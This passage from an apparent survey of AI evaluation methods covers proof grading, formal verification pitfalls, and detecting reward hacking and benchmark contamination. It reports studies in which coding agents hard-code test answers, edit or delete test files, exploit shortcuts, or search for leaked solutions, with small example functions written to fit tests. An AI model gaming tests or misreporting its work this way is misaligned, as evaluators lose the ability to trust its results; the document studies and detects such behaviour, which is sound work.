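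A different procedure helped some of these graders. For each possible mark from 0 to 7, the model writes the best case for giving that mark, then rates how fair each case is. A search algorithm assigns more of the ratings to the marks that remain plausible. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average bias to 0.3 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa rose only to 0.66. With 48 solutions, the gap between 0.66 and the human kappa of 0.76 could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the other models' much larger gaps.

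Planted errors may also be harder to find than natural ones, because the text around them comes from a correct solution. They are a good test of whether a grader reads every step, but they don't measure how often it would misjudge a model's ordinary proofs.

People struggle with this kind of diagnosis too. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, pairs of human graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Sometimes one grader rejected a proof because they did not know that a theorem it cited was real. An evaluator who wants labels for the reasoning as well as the answer should therefore plan for more than one expert per proof and a way to settle disagreements.

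### With and without a reference solution

*RefGrader* (2025) gives a reason partial credit is especially hard to judge without a reference solution. A model may know how to solve the problem its own way but not by the proof's approach, and then it can't tell how far the proof got. In the paper's tests, a grader reading a proof in one pass gave too many points to proofs worth 0 to 4 and was more accurate on those worth 5 or more.

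Ma and colleagues' proof grader, which uses a reference solution and a marking scheme, was far more accurate than simpler designs. Supporting material seems to have helped less with the planted errors. Ospanov and colleagues report that it raised kappa by an average of only 0.06, though the best result without it was just 0.53. Two small models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed less with the experts when given the material, because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

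The type of error probably explains some of the difference. A solution with a planted error matches the reference almost everywhere, so a grader that looks for similarities will find many. A model's own failed proof usually departs from the reference much earlier. The supporting material is worth giving to any strong grader, but it doesn't replace checking each step. A person should review proofs that take an approach missing from the marking scheme, since the IMO-Bench grader rejected an almost complete proof of that kind.

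### Reasoning about code

A program can pass its tests even though the model's explanation of it is wrong. To study graders of such explanations, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, assembled 732 examples of models' reasoning about code, each with a human label of correct or incorrect:

| Task | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing functions for existing projects (CoderEval) | 70 | 160 |
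| Fixing reported issues (SWE-bench) | 21 | 90 |
| Summarising code | 112 | 27 |
| Detecting bugs | 153 | 99 |

Experts provided the labels and agreed almost perfectly on the two newer sets (summarising and bug detection). The counts do not measure how often wrong reasoning led to right code, because many of the outputs were wrong too. The reasoning came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so the proportions would be different for current models.

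Li and colleagues applied three existing methods for scoring reasoning, all designed for tasks such as arithmetic and common-sense questions. The methods made 1,069 mistakes in total, nearly half of the roughly 2,200 verdicts expected if each method scored every example. They gave incorrect reasoning a high score in 709 cases and correct reasoning a low score in 360. The split between these two kinds of mistake depends on the cut-off between high and low scores, which Li and colleagues set at the middle of each scale.

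The causes of the mistakes are more useful than the totals. (GPT-5.2 made the diagnoses, and people who checked 65 of them found 61 valid.)

- *Unchecked claims.* The methods accepted plausible statements about a library or a project without looking them up. Of the mistakes with this cause, 85.4% were missed errors.
- *Unclear tasks.* When a task left something open, the methods tended to accept reasoning that treated one interpretation as certain.
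- *Self-made references.* One method has the grader write its own answer and use it as the standard. If the grader shares the model's misunderstanding, the two agree. Nearly all of the resulting mistakes (97.3%) were missed errors.
- *Bad ways of combining scores.* One method takes the lowest score of any step, so a single misjudged step condemns a sound argument. Another takes the average, so a fatal error disappears among many harmless steps.
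- *Poor understanding of code.* One method relied on language models trained on ordinary text, and it mostly rejected correct reasoning.

Li and colleagues' own method addresses several of these. A grader first scores the reasoning, and can search the web to check technical claims. A second call then subtracts points if the task was ambiguous and the reasoning ignored that. On the four datasets, this raised the AUROC by up to 0.26 over the earlier methods. For a coding task, an evaluator can often also give the grader the project and a way to run code. Many claims in an explanation, such as what a function returns for an empty list, are easy to test this way.

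### Defining a concept and using it

Wrong reasoning can also show up as a mismatch between two answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. In its best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

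They argue that exams for people contain only a few questions about each concept because a person who answers those correctly has usually understood it. If a model can answer the same questions while misunderstanding the concept in ways that people never do, its correct answers don't show that it understands the concept. They call this false appearance of understanding "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages in the story about Catherine the Great.

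Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to sort examples into true and false instances, write new instances, and edit existing ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, the average failure rate was 0.55 for sorting and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

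Sorting needs no grader because every example has a stored label. Definitions, new instances and edits are free text, so a person or a model has to judge them. A second experiment used the model as its own judge. The model wrote either an instance of a concept or a deliberate non-instance, and later had to say which of the two it was. If its answer contradicts what it set out to write, it made a mistake somewhere, and finding this out takes no human label. However, a model that makes the same mistake both times still passes the test.

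The main results come from models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the failure rates are no guide to current models, but the method remains useful. An evaluator who doubts that a high score reflects understanding can follow each correct definition with a few applications with known answers, and report how often the model gets both the definition and the applications right.

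### Proofs that a program can check

A proof checker removes the need for a grader to judge each step. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every inference against fixed logical rules. The result is pass or fail, as with a test suite, but a unit test checks a program only on particular inputs, while a formal proof can establish a statement for all whole numbers.

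*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) used this to evaluate 24 models. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, asks models to write, check and repair proofs in a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The problems are abstract logic, so remembered mathematical facts are of little use. DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.5% and 91% on MATH 500, a benchmark that grades final answers, but 49% and 94% on one of ProofGrid's basic proof-writing tasks. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. The experts' marks on IMO-Bench also put o3 ahead, although o4-mini had done slightly better on the final answers of the AIME, a well-known competition.

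A failed check can mean a bad argument or just a slip in notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checker therefore tolerates small deviations in form and reports the first substantive error. They also found that models often wrote an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same step when shown it alone, much as GPT-4o did with its rhyme. For an ordinary written proof, this suggests showing a grader doubtful steps one at a time, without the surrounding argument that makes them look natural.

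Lean is the most widely used language for checking proofs of serious mathematics. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. Lean can't determine whether the formal statement is what the author meant. Suppose a model has to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, a famous problem in number theory. One way to express this is that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. A model might instead write:

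`theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)`

This leaves out the condition that p is larger than n. p = 3 then works for every n, since 3 and 5 are both prime, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. Every step is valid and the theorem's name matches the famous problem, but the proof shows only that one pair of twin primes exists. A definition can cause the same problem if no object satisfies it, because any claim about all objects that satisfy it is then true and easy to prove.

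A person therefore still has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, though not the proof itself, which may be thousands of lines longer. They should also look for the word `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof, with only a warning, and list the axioms the proof uses, because an author can add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Translating the problem takes the most work, and Gonzalez and colleagues give the expense of writing problems formally as a reason such benchmarks stay small. If a model does the translation, someone who knows the subject should approve the formal statement before the model starts on the proof, because otherwise the model can end up proving something easier.

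## Detecting outputs that fit the tests but not the task

A program can pass its tests without doing what anyone wanted, just as a badly stated theorem can pass Lean. The most blatant way is to hard-code the answers to the tests. A less blatant way is to use a heuristic, a shortcut that works on many inputs, including the ones in the tests, but not on all of them. Other programs are honest attempts that mishandle an edge case, an unusual input that their author overlooked.

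When tests wrongly accept a program, they inflate the score by the same amount whether the program hard-codes the answer or makes a real attempt that is nearly correct. Only the real attempt is evidence that the model can almost do the task.

### Three wrong versions of one function

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns True if a whole number is prime. It can see four tests, for 2, 9, 13 and 20. The evaluator holds back four more, for 1, 17, 21 and 35. Here are three wrong versions:

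```python
def is_prime(n):            # hard-coded
    return n in (2, 13)

def is_prime(n):            # heuristic
    if n in (2, 3, 5):
        return True
    return n > 1 and n % 2 != 0 and n % 3 != 0 and n % 5 != 0

def is_prime(n):            # honest, but wrong for 1
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 1
    return True
```

| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Is the code correct? | Was it written to fit the tests? |
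|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 (fails 17) | No | Yes |
| Heuristic | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | No | Unclear |
| Honest | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 (fails 1) | No | No |

The last two columns give the answers a careful grader should reach. The held-out tests give the hard-coded version and the honest one the same score, and they accept the heuristic, which is wrong for 49, 77 and 91. A grader can distinguish the first version from the third at a glance, although it might overlook the missing check for 1. The heuristic is harder to classify because its author may have believed that three divisors were enough, or may have settled for something that passed.

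Better held-out tests would help. The heuristic is wrong for only three of the numbers from 1 to 100, so ten random tests from that range would miss the fault 73% of the time. It is wrong for about 19% of the numbers up to a million, so ten random tests from that wider range would miss the fault only 12% of the time. Held-out tests that resemble the visible ones are likely to miss the same faults.

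### From program repair to coding agents

As early as 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues) measured this problem in tools that repair programs automatically. The researchers collected buggy programs that students had written for six small assignments in a C course. Two repair tools deleted code, or copied it from elsewhere in the same program, until the program passed all the instructor's tests. The researchers then ran the patched programs on a second test suite, which they had developed independently of the first. The median patch passed only 75% of the second suite.

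The patches did better on the second suite when the tools had more of the instructor's tests to work with. But if a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break something as to fix something. The tools searched for any patch that passed, without a language model or any intent to cheat. The students also overfitted, although they never saw the tests and were told only how many they had passed.

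Other studies counted the patches that passed every test but were not general fixes. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites rates of 73–81% in one study and 92–98% in another.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out tests on coding agents that build whole systems, from a small data-file reader to an operating-system kernel. In each of its 30 tasks, the visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The measure is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

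Most agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. In the most blatant case, an agent that had to write a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search software kept the version with the higher visible score. In another case, a database that handled each feature in isolation passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones.

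Zhao and colleagues call this gap a measure of reward hacking, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but failed when combined. Combining features is also harder than building one, so an honest programmer of limited ability would produce a gap too. When the agents could also see some tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. A large gap is a good reason to distrust the visible score, but it doesn't prove that the model cheated. A program with a small gap can still be incorrect.

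### EvilGenie: tests and graders on the same solutions

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) directly compared held-out tests with graders. The researchers gave 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, to three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for the solution, the test cases and the script that ran them. It could edit all four files, so cheating was easy. The researchers had held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

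They then looked for cheating in three ways. They ran the held-out tests, checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and had several language models classify each solution as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. The models read the problem and the final code, but not the tests or the agent's working. If any method flagged a solution, a person reviewed it and made the final decision.

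Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. In one problem, any pair of numbers with a certain property is a correct answer, but for the input 1 the test accepts only (20250126, 1), out of a vast number of valid pairs. An agent can hardly pass that test without hard-coding the answer.

On the other 145 problems, the three agents produced 276 solutions that passed all the visible tests. The published percentages give these counts:

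| Type of solution | Passed the held-out tests | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 258 | 4 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 |
| Hard-coded | 0 | 2 |
| Correct, but the agent edited or deleted test files | 6 | 0 |

The held-out tests exposed both hard-coded solutions but only half of the heuristics. Four of the nine solutions they flagged were legitimate, but three used a method that was too slow and one missed an edge case. Each of these four failed only one held-out test.

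Checking only solutions that pass the visible tests would also miss some cheating. Claude Code hard-coded some answers on three of these problems, and two of those solutions still failed the visible tests.

The graders did better. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution, which had an adjustable parameter, and missed no known case of reward hacking. GPT-4.1 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made no known mistakes. Gabor and colleagues conclude that graders are highly effective on unambiguous problems and that held-out tests add little. In later runs with other models, they dropped the held-out tests and used GPT-5 as the only grader.

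### How far to trust the EvilGenie result

The 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code contained only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, most of them on the nine ambiguous problems. The rates for each agent imply that four were on the unambiguous ones. A grader that caught all four could still miss about half of such cases in the long run.

The study could also have overlooked cases that no detector flagged, because people reviewed 27 problems that the automatic methods had flagged but only spot-checked the rest. Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many bad solutions passed every test and escaped the graders, but the study can't rule out that some did.

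The held-out tests were also a weak baseline. Gabor and colleagues drew them at random from LiveCodeBench's own suites, so any gap in those suites affected both the visible and held-out tests. Some of Claude Code's heuristics solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. If 0 is right for nearly all the large inputs in the suite, holding back a few of them won't expose the heuristic. A second suite written independently, like the one Smith and colleagues used, might have caught more.

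The graders' task was also easy, because a contest problem has a precise statement and a short solution. Gabor and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which graders did much worse on SWE-bench tasks than on LiveCodeBench problems. They also compare their results with METR's on longer tasks, where the rate of false positives was 4.6%, compared with 1% for GPT-5 across all the EvilGenie problems.

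On the nine ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two cases of reward hacking and produced two false positives. Both misses involved the same faulty test, which expected an answer of 0 where the problem asked for a positive number. The agents had added special logic to pass it. GPT-5 had not seen the test, so the code could have looked like an ordinary mistake. In other disputed cases, the program calculated the right number and then matched it against known values to print exactly as many decimal places as the tests required. GPT-5 classified this as reward hacking and the human reviewers didn't, but either view is defensible.

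Agents cheat far more often on ambiguous problems. Codex hard-coded answers on 44% of the ambiguous problems but only 0.7% of the others, and Claude Code did so on 33% and 2.1%. Nine ambiguous problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large. OpenAI's audits found such problems in other benchmarks too. An evaluator who finds a hard-coded answer should therefore check whether a genuine solution could have passed.

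The reported rate of cheating also depends heavily on whether a study counts heuristics as cheating. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking in the strict sense, and 25.3% when heuristics were included.

Graders did much worse in a study of longer and less obvious cases. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a set of 517 coding conversations, averaging 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, with instructions to make any cheating gradual and hard to spot, and software engineers checked them. About half contain some form of reward hacking. The best grader, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63% when it compared several. Macro F1 is not the share of cases found, and guessing would score about 50% on it with an even mix.

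Cheating was harder for the graders to detect when they had to understand the purpose of the work than when it was visible in the form of the code. Because the records are synthetic and deliberately subtle, the scores don't predict how a grader would do on ordinary runs. But they show that success on short contest solutions doesn't carry over to long records.

### Honest bugs that look like cheating

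Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Countdown-Code* that a solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is not always a cheat. They trained small models that had learned to cheat and then gave them ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests each. Two of the resulting solutions show the difference between cheating and failing the hidden tests for other reasons.

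The first program had to sum a list of numbers. The visible tests used two lists, [1, 2, 3] and [1, 4, 9]. The program returned 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9], and 0 for everything else.

The second solution had to calculate how long a game character stays poisoned after a series of attacks. It used a general method with a bug in handling overlapping attacks, and the visible tests included no overlapping attacks. Both solutions pass the visible tests and fail to generalise, but Khalifa and colleagues count only the first as cheating.

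To separate such cases, they gave a small model, GPT-5-nano, the solution and both the visible and hidden tests. It flagged code that copied values from the visible tests or returned a constant chosen to satisfy them. The EvilGenie graders were not given the tests, so this grader was better able to recognise a special case written to pass a faulty test.

Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across eight model versions and two problem sets. The lowest kappa came with 96% raw agreement, presumably because that version rarely cheated, so most of the agreement was on clean code.

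Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need to judge the model's intent. The main task in *Countdown-Code* is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Khalifa and colleagues use a check the model can't access to compare the submitted expression with the original numbers and target. If a solution passes the model's copy of the test but fails this check, the model must have changed the puzzle or the test. This method needs no grader, but it works only when the evaluator has an exact and trustworthy check of the answer.

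### When two graders make the same mistakes

Evaluators often use a second grader to check the first. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) shows a limit of this method. In the benchmark, agents build prediction models from tables of synthetic data and try to improve a public test score. Each of three tasks contains a shortcut that raises the public score but doesn't help on a hidden test set. In one, records from the same source, such as one user or device, appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can look up that source's earlier values instead of predicting from the other columns, but the hidden set contains only new sources.

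Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded 1,258 runs based on the final code, a record of the agent's work, and its scores on the public and hidden tests. The two graders agreed on 93.6% of the runs (kappa 0.87) and on average classed 57.1% as reward hacking.

People then labelled 31 runs, most of them chosen because they were difficult. In 25 of these, the person and both graders all gave a clear verdict. Each grader matched the person on 19 of the 25 and erred on six, and five of those six errors were the same for both graders. The graders disagreed with each other on only two runs, and flagging those for human review would have missed the five shared errors.

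The sample is small and deliberately hard, so 19 out of 25 isn't an estimate of the graders' accuracy on typical runs. But it shows that 93.6% agreement can't be used as a measure of accuracy. A third grader, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of all runs, but all three could still make the same errors.

The two graders disagreed most on a task with random labels, where no honest method can be expected to do better than 50%. Claude classed 11.7% of those runs as reward hacking and GPT-5.4 classed 21.0% (kappa 0.52). Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the graders using different thresholds for how far above 50% a score could be by luck.

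On the random-label task, the median drop in accuracy from the public to the hidden test was 25 percentage points for runs classed as reward hacking and 0.5 points for the others. Prasad and colleagues treat this as a check that the verdicts are consistent with the hidden scores rather than as validation, because the graders had seen those scores before deciding.

The definition of cheating is also debatable. In half the runs, the instructions told the agent to get the best score and not to use the test labels. Looking up a user's earlier values breaks neither rule, and it would be a sensible method if future data came from the same users. In the other half, the instructions explicitly ruled out gains from this overlap in users. The rate of reward hacking was 60.2% without this rule and 54.0% with it. The second figure is better evidence of cheating, because those agents had been told not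 to exploit the overlap.

### Reading the record of the work

A model can also find an existing correct answer and submit it as its own. The output would pass any held-out tests and would look right to a grader that read only the code. To detect this, the evaluator has to examine what the model did while it worked.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), published in November, reports such a measurement. Eight recent coding models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each. Gui removed the answers from the environment and blocked internet access, then used only the recorded actions and reasoning, not tests or final code, to identify attempts to obtain an answer. Routine inspection of a project did not count as an attempt, nor did recalling a fix from training data.

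Nearly all eight models made such attempts. At least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to try on the harder tasks. The baseline model had one flagged behaviour, on a task where Gui considers it ordinary engineering. Some models gave up the search and then worked out a fix themselves, so their final code would have shown no trace of the attempt.

The results record whether a behaviour occurred in any of a model's three runs at a task, so they don't give a rate per run. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke the behaviour and did not test any GPT models. Some of the flagged actions could have had an innocent purpose, as Gui accepts for the baseline, and the paper doesn't report a second reader's verdicts on the same records. Gui's explanation is that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but Gui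 observed only finished models and did not test how they learned it.

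## Detecting models that have overfitted to a benchmark

A model that learned a benchmark's solutions during training doesn't need to search for them while it works, so the record of its work may contain nothing suspicious. The output may look normal too, because a memorised solution can be correct.

A high total score is not evidence of overfitting. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the effect of training one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three different sets of data. With 15,000 ordinary examples, the model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. With about 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of every benchmark item, it averaged 53.3%. Its highest average, 61.2%, came from training on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no benchmark items.

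To detect overfitting, an evaluator has to compare the model's score on the benchmark with its score on equally hard items that aren't in the benchmark.

### Fresh and altered items

Two projects from 2024 did this for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. For GSM1k, people wrote new problems in the same style. GSM-Symbolic turned GSM8K's problems into templates and changed the names and numbers.

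Altered items are cheaper to make and usually stay close to the originals in difficulty. But a model that has memorised the steps of a solution can apply them to new numbers, so altered items can miss some overfitting. Fresh items are a stronger test, although it is harder to match their difficulty to the old ones. The procedure is similar for both:

1. Draw a random sample of the benchmark's items. For each one, write a new item or an altered version that needs the same skill, the same number of steps and the same form of answer. Don't discard new items because current models find them easy, since that would make the new set harder than the old one.
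2. Work out every answer again and have a second person check it. A change of numbers can turn an easy sum into a hard one, or leave a problem about buses with the answer 7.5.
3. Compare the difficulty of the two sets using people who have not seen the benchmark, or models whose training ended before it came out.
4. Run all the models on both sets with the same prompt and settings, and report the difference in scores with a confidence interval.

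Suppose an evaluator suspects that Model A has overfitted to a benchmark. The evaluator takes 500 of the benchmark's items and writes 500 new ones. Model B finished training before the benchmark came out, so it can't have seen the old items.

| | Old items | New items | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 78% | 12 ± 4.5 points |
| Model B | 80% | 73% | 7 ± 5.2 points |

Model A's margin is 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/500), or 4.5 points, so its 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But model B also does worse on the new items, which suggests that they are harder. Only the 5 points by which A's gap exceeds B's can count as evidence of overfitting. The margin on those 5 points is 6.9, so the evaluator can't yet say that A has overfitted. With 2,000 items in each set, the same scores would give a difference of 5 ± 3.4 points, which would be reasonable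 evidence.

These margins treat the two models' results as independent. But both models answered the same items, so the evaluator can subtract B's result from A's on each item and calculate the margin from those differences. This margin will usually be narrower, because the models tend to fail on the same items.

Evaluators can also use fewer items if they compare each altered item with its original. Suppose a model solves 450 of 500 original problems and 420 of the altered versions. It fails the altered version of 50 problems it had solved, and solves the altered version of 20 it had failed. Its score drops by 6 points, with a margin of error of 3.2 points if the evaluator compares the results pair by pair and 4.2 points if they compare only the two totals.

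*CoEval* (2026) reports a similar comparison with deliberate contamination. The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on 100 fresh ones:

| | Public items | Fresh items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before this training | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B after it | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

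The untrained version's gap suggests that the fresh items were harder, and subtracting it attributes about 16 points of the trained model's gap to memorisation. Subtracting GPT-4o-mini's much smaller gap instead would attribute 22.5 points to memorisation. A comparison model should therefore be about as capable as the suspected model, and several are better than one. Training also raised the small model's score on fresh items by 21 points, so the model learned more than the 200 answers. With 100 fresh items, each fresh score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points.

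### Current models on altered coding tasks

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports how two current models performed in November on MaxxBench, an altered version of 89 coding tasks from DeepSWE. MaxxBench changes each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered ones.

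Each model made four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. If the attempts are treated as independent, each drop has a margin of error of about 8 points, so both drops are probably real. Their cause is less clear, because Qin and colleagues did not include a model known to be free of DeepSWE data, and an unusual requirement gives any model one more thing to get wrong. The two models lost similar amounts, as they also would if the altered tasks were harder. The results are consistent with overfitting, but a difference in difficulty could also explain them.

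### Models that recite a benchmark

Some models produce much more direct evidence of contamination. Qin and colleagues examined four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Evaluators usually show a base model several solved examples and then a question. Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing after answering, and checked whether the extra text contained other items from the same benchmark. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

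Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1%. In one case, the ERNIE model answered problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 with their reference solutions, including the original misspelling "examble".

Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The last column below, which follows from the published figures, gives ERNIE's score on the items it did not recite:

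| Benchmark | Items recited | Original score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Score on the remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

The recalculated scores are too harsh because they count every recited item as one that ERNIE could not have solved without memorising it. ERNIE did almost as well on the items it did not recite. It may be able to solve those, or it may have memorised them without reciting them in this experiment. Recitation proves that the items were in the training data, but an evaluator still needs fresh items to measure how well the model does on problems it has not seen.

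Another check is to hide part of an item and ask the model to restore it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 restored the hidden part less often for newly generated items than for items from existing benchmarks. A model can guess some hidden parts because they follow a pattern, so its success rate on new items is a useful baseline.

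HumanEval's problems were new in 2021, but once problems are public, they don't stay new to models. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench, two coding benchmarks that keep adding recent tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, and its developers compared the tasks with 93 public datasets to look for overlap. OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with passwords and marking them with canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find and remove the benchmark files from training data.

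### Using models to find memorised solutions

Graders are more useful for finding signs of memorization than for judging a finished answer. In February 2026, OpenAI described how it used models to look for such signs in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A model that meets a requirement missing from the prompt has probably learned it elsewhere, so the faulty test accidentally helped detect contamination. GPT-5.2 may have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but either source would raise its score.

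OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, tests and reference solution, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A grader labelled how much each reply revealed about the task, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second grader checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

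All three models could reproduce a reference solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, but the published examples differ in strength:

- Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the new pattern for valid usernames in Django. A guess is very unlikely to explain this.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. A good programmer might have added that check too.
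- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library astropy word for word. But the fix had deleted those lines, so a model could have learned them from an older version of astropy without ever seeing the fix.

Comparing a benchmark's code with similar code from elsewhere helps to distinguish memorization from guessing. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* cites a 2025 study in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench's reference solutions far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized, or estimate how much memorization had raised the scores. When it applied its method to SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorization and no complete solution.

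A grader can also check a model's reasoning for memories of the benchmark. Qin and colleagues did this on Terminal-Bench 4.0, repeating an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker. Their grader looked for rules that exist only in the hidden tests and that the model had not seen in the instructions or any earlier tool output. It flagged Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63 tasks and the older Kimi K3 on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the grader flagged K3.1 Pro on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six.

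In one task, K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to a calculation and had a physical reason to do so, but left it out because it wrongly believed that its instructions forbade it. The hidden test accepted the uncorrected result. Other cases are weaker. K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test enforced in a music task, but it might have inferred them from the conventional ranges in textbooks. Qin and colleagues call the flagged cases candidates. The best evidence that they reflect memory comes from the earlier study, in which the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old rule.

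### BenchMarker

Graders can also check a benchmark's items before any model attempts them. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for three faults in multiple-choice items. An item is contaminated if it appears online. It has a shortcut if models can choose the right option without seeing the question. It has a writing error if it breaks one of 19 rules that educators use, such as having only one correct answer.

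Balepur and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of flagged items that have the fault, and recall is the share of faulty items that the grader flags. They report precision only for contamination, but their other figures imply these approximate values for the strongest models:

| Fault | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 71% | 86% | about 56% |
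| Shortcuts | 82% | about 75% | about 75% |
| Writing errors | 82% | about 65% | about 65% |

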